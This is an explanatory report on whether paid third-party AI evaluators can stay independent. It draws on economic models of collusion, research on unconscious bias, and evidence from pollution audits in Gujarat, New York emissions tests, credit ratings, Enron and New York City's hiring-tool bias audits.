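Competition makes private auditors quick and inventive, but it also gives developers more alternatives, which makes each auditor easier to replace. An evaluator with unique expertise is hard to replace, so it can be blunt with less risk of losing the work. That expertise only protects it if the developer needs an outside evaluation. Where no law or customer requires one, the developer can drop a blunt evaluator and not hire another.

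New auditors sometimes offer a discount to win a client, hoping to make money on later work. Moore and colleagues cite some evidence that this practice, known as low-balling, makes auditors more willing to go along with clients, but they also cite work that suggests the opposite. A rational auditor would ignore the money it has already lost and consider only what it can still earn. People may find that harder if they have told their investors that the client will become profitable next year.

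### How side deals defeat supervision

In the inequality, the auditor decides on its own whether to go easy on the developer. The economist Jean Tirole studied what happens when the auditor and the company can make a deal. His working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models three parties: a principal who wants a job done well, an agent who does the job, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. In one of his examples, a bank relies on an auditor's report about a company that is about to change hands.

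Tirole illustrates the model with a factory. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports how many faults it contains. The owner sees only that the parts arrived. If the owner can observe every payment, they can easily get an honest report by paying the engineer the same wage whatever the engineer reports. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the owner can set the worker's pay according to the report.

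The solution fails if the worker and the engineer can exchange favours that the owner does not see. A report of many faults cuts the worker's pay, so the worker will give up part of that pay for a better report. The engineer earns the same wage either way and so gains by accepting. In Tirole's extreme case, where the owner learns nothing else about quality, the engineer's report becomes worthless and the owner would not hire one.

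To prevent a side deal, the principal must ensure that the supervisor and the agent together earn at least as much from a true report as from any false one they could agree on. If a report of faults would cost the worker $100, the engineer needs a bonus of at least $100 for making it, or the worker can outbid the owner. The bonus can be smaller if a favour is worth less to the engineer than the worker gives up to provide it. If the worker gives up $100 to provide a favour worth only $60 to the engineer, a bonus of $60 is enough. The engineer must also be unable to invent faults, or the owner would end up paying for false alarms.

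In AI auditing, the developer is the agent, the auditor is the supervisor, and the principal is everyone who relies on the report, including customers, insurers and the public. They usually pay the auditor nothing for finding a problem, while the developer may save a great deal if the auditor overlooks it. If an unfavourable report would delay a launch and cost the developer $50 million, the developer could offer the auditor favours worth up to that amount. If those favours were worth as much to the auditor as they cost the developer, the auditor would need a $50 million reward for reporting honestly, which is far more than any existing arrangement pays.

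Real favours do lose value in the exchange, and most professionals would refuse an open bribe. Tirole expected hidden transfers to be mostly non-monetary. The client-pays model makes an exchange easier than in his factory example, because the developer already pays the auditor openly. The developer can reward a lenient report with another contract, which looks like any other business decision.

Tirole also concluded that when the principal can observe an outcome related to the true quality of the work, it can tie the supervisor's reward to that outcome, which gives the supervisor a reason to check carefully. AI lacks a reliable later event of this kind, so a lenient audit is less likely to be discovered and the public has little on which to base a reward. Tirole argued too that long relationships help supervisors and agents enforce their deals, since each can return the other's favours. This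 is one reason some people want developers to rotate their auditors.

The developer can also reward an auditor for not looking for problems. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish an agreement to misreport a finding from a payment to stop monitoring before there is a finding to report. For example, an AI evaluator might agree to leave out the one test it expects the model to fail. Everything in its report could still be true. To detect this, outsiders would have to ask who chose the tests and why, and a narrow scope often has an innocent explanation, such as a shortage of time.

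### Bias without a bargain

So far, we have assumed that the auditor knows the true result and decides whether to report it. Moore and colleagues think unconscious bias is far more common than deliberate corruption. They describe "moral seduction", a gradual build-up of pressures that slants professionals' conclusions without their noticing.

People who want to reach a particular conclusion pay more attention to evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically. This can easily affect AI evaluations. When a model appears to deceive its user, for example, the evaluator has to decide whether the behaviour is a real tendency or a product of the artificial test. An evaluator who hopes that the model is safe may spend a week looking for flaws in the alarming result but accept a reassuring one after an hour. Each extra check is good scientific practice, but the evaluation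 is biased if alarming results get more checks than reassuring ones.

People also find it easier to go along with someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more cautious about favouring themselves when they had to write their own proposal than when they only approved or rejected another person's. Financial auditors mostly judge accounts that the client has prepared, and an AI auditor that reviews a developer's draft safety assessment is in a similar position. An auditor that runs its own tests and writes its own conclusions has more protection against this bias.

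Unconscious bias could turn into collusion through a series of small concessions, without anybody choosing to be corrupt at the start. Moore and colleagues offer the following sequence as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of the energy company Enron. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of the rules. The next year, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would raise the question of why the auditor had approved the earlier practice. In the third year, the auditor accepts a clear violation and hopes that the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are covering up the violation together.

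Experiments support the idea that biased people believe what they report. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that a link to an interested party influenced people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. This weakens the case for relying on penalties, because a larger L only deters an auditor who realises that the report is too mild.

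An unconsciously biased auditor has no understanding with the developer and believes its own report, so the bias is not collusion, but it still misleads the report's readers. Such bias is also nearly impossible to prove in any single case, because an auditor who never intended to mislead anyone leaves no incriminating memo. In hearings in 2000, SEC commissioners looked for an email or memo showing that consulting work had corrupted an audit, and the industry's lobbyists replied that nobody had produced one. Moore and colleagues compare looking for such evidence to demanding proof that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer.

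Auditors' own assurances don't settle the matter either, because the theory predicts that even biased auditors will believe they are impartial. In 2000, a representative of the accounting profession told the SEC, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being", and he may well have meant it.

*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, an earlier article on the same psychology, goes too far in concluding that impartiality is impossible under the existing arrangements. A tendency that appears on average across many people may be absent in some auditors, and it may not change the conclusion of every audit.

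### Jobs, shares and friendships

An evaluator's staff have interests that differ from their employer's. A researcher who hopes to work for the developer has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the evaluator is a non-profit that charges no fee. If the researcher softens a report, the evaluator might lose its reputation over it several years later, after the researcher has moved to the developer.

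Moving from a developer to an auditor can also create a conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some assessors may come from AI companies, whose employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. A former employee could therefore be testing a model while holding shares that would fall in value if the test went badly. This conflict can arise without any bad intent or any offer from the developer.

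Shared social circles are the hardest influence to measure. Psychologists have found that people favour members of their own group even when the group is based on something trivial, and Moore and colleagues cite research in which a superficial link to one side changed how people interpreted ambiguous information. AI evaluators and developers often have much more in common than that, including past jobs at the same companies. A critical report may disappoint former colleagues the evaluator will keep seeing.

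Those ties can also make an evaluator better at the job. A former employee knows which claims to doubt and where problems tend to go unnoticed. Moore and colleagues acknowledge the argument that people with a stake in a field are often the ones who know the most about it, and they agree that removing every conflict of interest would be prohibitively expensive. But they object to the assumption that high professional standards will take care of the conflicts that remain.

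Whom auditors answer to also matters. People who must justify themselves to an audience whose opinion they already know tend to look for reasons to agree with it. Financial auditors answer mainly to their clients and to superiors who want to keep those clients. Moore and colleagues report that people think more self-critically when they respect their audience's expertise and cannot guess its views. Outside scientists who had no part in the contract might be such an audience for an AI evaluator.

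### When reputation keeps an auditor honest

Reputation is an auditor's main asset. Outsiders pay attention to an external audit because they believe it is independent. Moore and colleagues accept that outside auditors would otherwise have no reason to exist, since a company's own auditors could do the work. On this view, an auditor would be foolish to risk its whole business to please one client.

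The argument is stronger than it first appears, because a client that pays more (a higher V) can also do more damage (a higher L). Reynolds and Francis give the example of a lawsuit over an audit of General Motors. If plaintiffs claimed damages for a fall of just 10% in the company's market value, the claim would exceed the annual global revenue of any of the largest accounting firms.

Reynolds and Francis concluded that local offices were stricter with their larger clients than with their smaller ones because the fear of losing their reputation outweighed their financial dependence on those clients. Francis sent the paper to the SEC in 2000, when the agency was considering a ban on consulting work for audit clients. His professorship was named after KPMG, one of the firms the ban would have affected. Readers should know about this connection, but it does not show that the result is wrong,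 just as an evaluator's contract with OpenAI does not show that the evaluator's findings are wrong.

Concern for its reputation can deter an auditor from doing bad work only if outsiders would find out. Auditing is a credence good, meaning that buyers struggle to judge its quality even after paying for it. *Auditor reputation, client IPOs, and audit firm data breaches* summarises research that found auditors' reputations decline when their lapses are publicly observable.

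Outsiders also have to act on what they learn. A developer will pay for a strict auditor if insurers, regulators or large customers reject reports from lenient ones. If these outsiders only check that an outside evaluation took place, the developer can hire any evaluator. The people who write the report must also share in any loss to the auditing firm. Moore and colleagues doubt that a distant and uncertain threat to the firm can outweigh an immediate benefit to the person who manages the client.

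In AI, tests of ordinary performance best meet these conditions. A company that buys a voice agent after a favorable evaluation will soon notice if the agent cannot handle calls, and can blame the evaluator. Tests for rare or deliberately hidden dangers meet the conditions far less well, because years may pass without any sign that a report was too mild.

Some evaluators of dangerous capabilities have a reputation to lose among scientists and donors. This gives them a stronger reason to be honest if they publish their methods and other researchers can test the same model. Reputation does much less to keep even a well-regarded evaluator honest if it works under a confidential contract on a model that nobody else can examine.

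## What happened in other industries when the audited firm chose and paid the auditor?

Mökander and colleagues based their warning about collusion on a single experiment, in which researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment is unusually strong evidence on the client-pays model because the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements at the same factories.

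### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and water, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator had to recertify them every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

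The audit reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Plants under the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the samples they reported. The regulator believed the reports were inaccurate and gave most of them only a cursory review.

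The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues left about half of them under the ordinary system and moved the rest, chosen at random, to a new one with four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
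- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks usually took place within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the ordinary system, whose auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot) from boiler chimneys, but in the back-checks 59% were over it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

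Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor who measured a very low reading would have had no reason to hide it from the regulator, so these auditors probably wrote down a number just under the limit because that cost less than taking a sample. Some of the false reports therefore came from auditors who sold reports without doing the work, rather than from auditors who found violations and covered them up.

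Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings across all pollutants were within the legal limit, but only 56% of the back-check readings were. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some false reporting remained, since auditors in the new system put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The same audit firm could be lenient or strict depending on who had hired it and whether anyone would check its work, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the new system.

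Some plants then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference was due to a few extreme readings at plants under the ordinary system. Capping those readings reduced the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had reasons to believe the readings were genuine.

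The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because plants just over the limit faced little risk of a severe penalty, even if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

### Which part of the reform mattered?

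The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They had too few plants to test each one separately.

Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the new system, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no such jump at the other plants. But the bonuses started everywhere in the new system at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. There were also tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately under the ordinary system after one of their plants had received a back-check.

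Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform would have been much weaker alone. An auditor who got a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Back-checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients. Randomly assigned auditors would not take real measurements if the fee was too low to pay for them. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test the parts separately.

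The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive. They also warn that the results might weaken over time if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

Bonuses for accuracy were less effective in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's laboratory experiment on conflicts of interest. Participants estimated a company's value as auditors for either the buyer or the seller. Both groups had the same information, but the sellers' auditors gave higher estimates, even when they gave them privately and were rewarded for accuracy.

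The results may have differed because the tasks were different. In Gujarat, an auditor could earn the bonus by taking a sample and writing down the number. The laboratory participants had to weigh ambiguous information instead of recording a measurement, so an unconscious preference could more easily influence their answers. However, they were playing a role for a short time, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the bias would be among professionals with a reputation to protect.

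### Emissions tests in New York

The Gujarat reform changed who hired the auditors but did not test whether more competition between them makes reports worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined that question using car emissions tests in New York State.

Licensed private garages, petrol stations and car dealers carry out these tests. The state sets the price, which during the study was about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a station can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Most stations also repair cars, and a regular customer may spend far more on repairs than on tests. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year.

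The researchers analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They then compared pass rates, allowing for the year of the test, the local area, and each car's make, model, age and mileage.

Each extra rival raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points. This is small relative to the 93% of cars that passed, but larger relative to the 7% that failed. The researchers describe it as roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that should fail. The first rival had about three times this average effect. They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no station had had a rival nearby.

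Several patterns suggest that stations were bending the results to keep customers:

- Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university. They have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby.
- Competition raised pass rates for cars built from 1996 to 2000 but had little effect on newer ones, which were harder to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets indicators that show whether its computer has finished checking itself. The rules allowed two unfinished indicators on the older cars and only one on the newer.
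- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch stations, and competition had no measurable effect on their results.
- Stations in their first year responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. About three-quarters of new stations closed within two years, so they badly needed customers.

Bennett and colleagues did not observe anyone cheating and acknowledge that they cannot prove cause and effect. Stations choose where to open, and places that attract many stations may differ in ways the data do not capture. The results vary by type of car and station, which makes an innocent explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

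Competition also seems to increase leniency that would exist without it. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, cited by Bennett and colleagues, estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed an older type of test passed fraudulently. Adding one more rival changes the results by much less than that. Even a station with no close competitor wants to keep its customers, who can drive to one further away.

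New York and Gujarat both set the fee in advance, but New York drivers could still choose the station. That fits Duflo and colleagues' argument that a fixed fee is not enough if clients can shop for a result. Oversight did not solve the problem either. In 2010, the last year Bennett and colleagues studied, state officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks and revoked 66 licences.

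### A third credit rating agency

A credit rating is a grade that estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The highest is AAA, and grades below BBB− are called "speculative". Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings, while investors can read them for free.

Credit rating agencies originally charged investors. They switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying spread and let investors share ratings without paying for them. Similarly, it's hard to get customers and the public to pay for AI audits, because they can use a report for free once the auditor publishes it.

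Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating market until Fitch expanded. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this variation, with data from 1995 to 2006, to examine how the two older agencies' ratings changed as Fitch gained market share in an industry.

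The older agencies became more generous. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step better than expected, for example A instead of A−. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time and allowed for its finances, the figure fell to about one in nine, with weaker statistical evidence. For individual bonds, the figure was about one in 17.

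The ratings also became less informative, a problem investors could not fix by adjusting for the higher grades. They matched the market's view of bonds less closely and were worse at predicting which companies would default. In one analysis, companies with speculative grades were 7.7 times as likely as companies with better grades to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

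Opinion shopping is unlikely to be the main reason. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly all corporate bonds sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so a company could not avoid a bad rating by refusing to pay for it. Becker and Milbourn think that competition instead made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects rivals to take some of its future business even if it rates honestly has less to lose by being lenient now.

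Fitch did not enter industries at random. It might, for instance, have grown fastest where defaults were hard to predict, which would have made every agency's ratings look worse. Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. They also repeated the analysis using the growth predicted from Fitch's 1995 market shares, which later events could not have influenced. These checks make their interpretation more credible, but the study was not an experiment.

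Competition can also improve judgements. Becker and Milbourn cite one study in which a second agency's entry made ratings of insurance companies more informative, and another that found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Those analysts are paid indirectly by investors, not by the companies they write about, and their short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Bond issuers, by contrast, pay for their own ratings, and many bonds take ten or twenty years to mature. The harm may therefore come from firms competing to please the organisation they examine, especially when mistakes take a long time to emerge, rather than from competition itself.

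Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, studied securities backed by bundles of mortgages and other loans. They found that rating agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, after allowing for each deal's credit risk and for lasting differences between issuers. The advantage was larger for very complex deals and for those issued during the credit boom. Issuers may also have taken more business to agencies that already favoured them, but either pattern is what one would expect if clients can reward leniency.

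Two other studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored complex securities judged them more accurately than the more commercially minded team that rated them. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so some staff evidently had better information than the published ratings reflected.

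### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. The other services more than doubled the fees that Andersen could lose by upsetting Enron. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered much more to the Houston office that handled the account.

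These figures do not prove that the other fees caused the bad audits, since $25 million a year was already a strong reason to keep a client. Congress still restricted the services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the SEC also recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but the reform did not include this, and companies continued to choose and pay their auditors.

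Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. In January 2002, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, and clients began to leave. Many more left after prosecutors charged the firm in March, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The US Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005.

Andersen's collapse shows that clients can destroy an auditor within months by leaving, but it is weaker evidence that they punish poor auditing. The criminal case gave them another reason to leave, because a convicted firm might not have been able to sign their accounts. Most clients, including Enron, had stayed after Andersen paid $7 million in June 2001 to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management.

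### How far the cases apply to AI

An AI evaluation can resemble a pollution reading or a credit rating, depending on what it measures. The table compares the conditions under which outsiders might catch a lenient auditor.

| Audit | What can outsiders check the report against? | Who are the clients? | When do errors surface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution in Gujarat | A new sample from the same place | Hundreds of plants | Within weeks if someone repeats the measurement |
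| Car emissions in New York | A new test of the same car | Millions of drivers | Rarely, unless officials check |
| Corporate credit ratings | Later defaults | Thousands of bond issuers | Often after years |
| Company accounts | Transactions, cash and other records | Thousands of listed companies | Often after years, sometimes in a bankruptcy |
| Frontier AI models | A repeat test, if evaluators agree on the method | A few developers | Within days for a weak safeguard, perhaps never for a hidden tendency |

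Back-checks were effective in Gujarat because two honest people who sampled the same chimney would usually get similar results. The same is true of an AI benchmark with fixed questions and a clear scoring rule. A model can be easier to check than a factory because the developer can keep an exact copy for a second evaluator to test, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

It is much harder to check whether a model would deceive its users or help with a sophisticated attack, because honest evaluators who use different methods may reach different conclusions. The company valuation experiment and the complex securities that Efing and Hau studied are closer comparisons here than the pollution audits, because both left plenty of room for judgement.

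A frontier evaluator that angers a developer could lose a large part of its income or access, whereas a New York station that fails a car risks losing only one of many customers. But a developer that wants a specialist in biological risks or deceptive behaviour has fewer alternatives than a driver, who can find a nearly identical service nearby. The New York results suggest that if more evaluators enter the market, those seeking their first clients would feel the most pressure to be lenient.

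The small number of clients also makes leniency harder to detect. Bennett and colleagues needed millions of tests to find a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Frontier developers release a few dozen models a year at most, and each evaluation differs from the last. Even a much larger bias could go unnoticed in so little data. The lack of statistical evidence that AI evaluators favour their clients is therefore little reassurance, though it isn't evidence of collusion either.

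Some errors in AI evaluations surface quickly. If an evaluator says that a model's safeguards are strong, thousands of users can try to break them on the day of release. In such cases, competition might benefit an evaluator's reputation, as it seems to among stock analysts. An error in judging that a model has no hidden harmful tendencies could take years to surface, like an error in rating a twenty-year bond.

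The rate of false reports in Gujarat is a poor guide to the rate in AI. The plants bought audits because a court required them to, and many apparently wanted the cheapest document that would satisfy the regulator. AI developers have more reason to pay for real testing, at least for faults that would bother their customers. But where audits are voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can skip the audit, which Gujarat's plants could not legally do.

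Accurate reports reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to punish it. Plants just over the pollution limit also had honest auditors but barely reduced their pollution. A developer that can release a model whatever the auditor finds is in much the same position, unless its customers, insurers or a regulator act on the report.

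## What have paid audits of hiring tools and online platforms shown?

New York City requires private audits of software that helps employers choose staff, and the European Union requires them for the algorithms of the largest online platforms. In both places, the audited company hires the auditor. These audits are closer to the work of AI evaluators than pollution or emissions tests are.

A mild report may mean that the auditor was lenient, that the law required a check so narrow that a harmful system could pass even an honest audit, or that the auditor lacked the data to find the problem. Only leniency can amount to collusion. In New York, employers may also have withheld the worst reports.

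### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

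The employer hires the auditor, who must be an expert with no financial stake in the company or the audit's outcome. The auditor may still charge a fee and stand to earn another the next year, because the employer must buy a new audit annually.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants. The women's selection rate (45%) divided by the men's (60%) gives an impact ratio of 0.75. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor makes these comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

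Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to fix a biased tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. It also does not require auditors to check for bias by age or disability, so an honest auditor can meet every requirement and still miss serious discrimination.

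### Why so few employers published audits

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use the same software and have different obligations. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each site and found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers drew their sample mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the whole job market.

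Wright and colleagues do not accuse the other employers of breaking the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers use "null compliance" to describe cases in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation.

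Employers also have a reason to keep a bad report private. The city can fine them $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published ratio below 0.8 could help federal regulators or rejected applicants bring a case that costs the employer far more.

For a companion study, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who work in the audit industry. Wright and colleagues report that several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered, then declined to publish the audit. Interviewees also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Auditors have a commercial interest in saying that tools need auditing, but their account does not match the published results, in which only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8.

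One employer had taken its report down before the study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not respond to the researchers, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

If employers withhold bad results, honest auditors can look lenient. Suppose 100 employers buy accurate audits, and half of the audits reveal a ratio below 0.8. If all 50 employers with good results publish them but only five of the others do, 50 of the 55 published reports (91%) will show a ratio of at least 0.8.

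### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every bias audit published under the law. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. Three firms produced more than half of the reports: Holistic AI (20%), DCI Consulting Group (20%) and BABL AI (16%). The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

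Of these audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons that involved race, not sex alone. Auditors therefore gave their clients unfavorable results, and some clients published them, which is evidence that the auditors were not uniformly lenient.

The figure is not directly comparable with the nine low ratios in 386 (2.3%), because the two studies counted different things. Wright and colleagues had 13 distinct reports, with an average of about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are distributed randomly, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one low ratio. The later study is therefore not evidence that hiring tools became more biased or that auditors became stricter.

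Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several it was unknown for a large majority of applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. The sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall to 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and the ratio to 0.6. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them all, the rate would rise to 95 ÷ 150, or 63%, and the ratio to about 1.27.

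Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range for each group wherever the audit disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, because the missing applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, that share fell to 28%. Either way, many of the reassuring figures are uncertain even if the auditor calculated them correctly.

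The law lets auditors use artificial test data when records of real applicants are too few, and 16% of the reports used such data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so such an audit would find little bias however the tool scores real applicants.

Auditors can also legally pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that had posted the report. For example, reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some of the same results. In all four, DCI had audited tools from the hiring software company HireVue. Pooling might explain the overlap, but readers can learn little from these reports about how any one employer treats its applicants.

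### Could leniency explain the results?

Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that judged whether tools "passed" various standards, even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool in any respect. The auditor may have had low standards, or clients whose tools failed may have kept their reports private. Finding out would require a list of all its audits, including the unpublished ones. The city doesn't keep a central public collection of even the published reports.

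Even with poor data, an auditor may be able to be lenient by choosing which data to use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules do not stop auditors from leaving out particular periods, as long as they disclose it. An auditor trying to please a client could look for the period with the best ratios and still describe the choice accurately in the report. Auditors must also decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

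Gerchick and colleagues report that the audit providers Groves and colleagues interviewed feared bad actors would pick favourable data or follow only the letter of the law. The providers had also struggled to get the data they needed. Most employers lease their tools from outside vendors, so employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's training data and internal systems. The city regulates the employer but often has no power over the vendor.

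In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list data requirements and reliability among the law's challenges. They work for Eticas.ai, which developed software to help employers comply, so they benefit if the law keeps creating work. But their criticism is consistent with what independent researchers found.

Auditors have few professional rules to settle these choices. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Working it out*, a research project on Local Law 144, notes that they have no standardised practices. This leaves room for opinion shopping, but there is little sign of it so far. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from both 2023 and 2024 in 13 cases, and almost all used the same auditor in both years. An employer might keep an auditor because it is lenient, because it does good work, or because switching is inconvenient.

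### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells the bias audits that the law requires, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

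The review called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review criticised how the city handled complaints and found the city's compliance reviews inaccurate. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide for employers.

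The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter republished by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Wright and colleagues had warned of this in 2024. The law relied on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

The 17 cases are about whether employers complied, and they don't show that any auditor reported false numbers. Checking the auditors would require someone else to repeat their calculations on the original data, much as engineering staff rechecked pollution samples in Gujarat.

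DCI reports that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed the enforcement gaps among developments employers should know about. It also described an Illinois law that has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026. New York City, by contrast, only requires employers to measure outcomes and publish them.

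### Two voluntary audits

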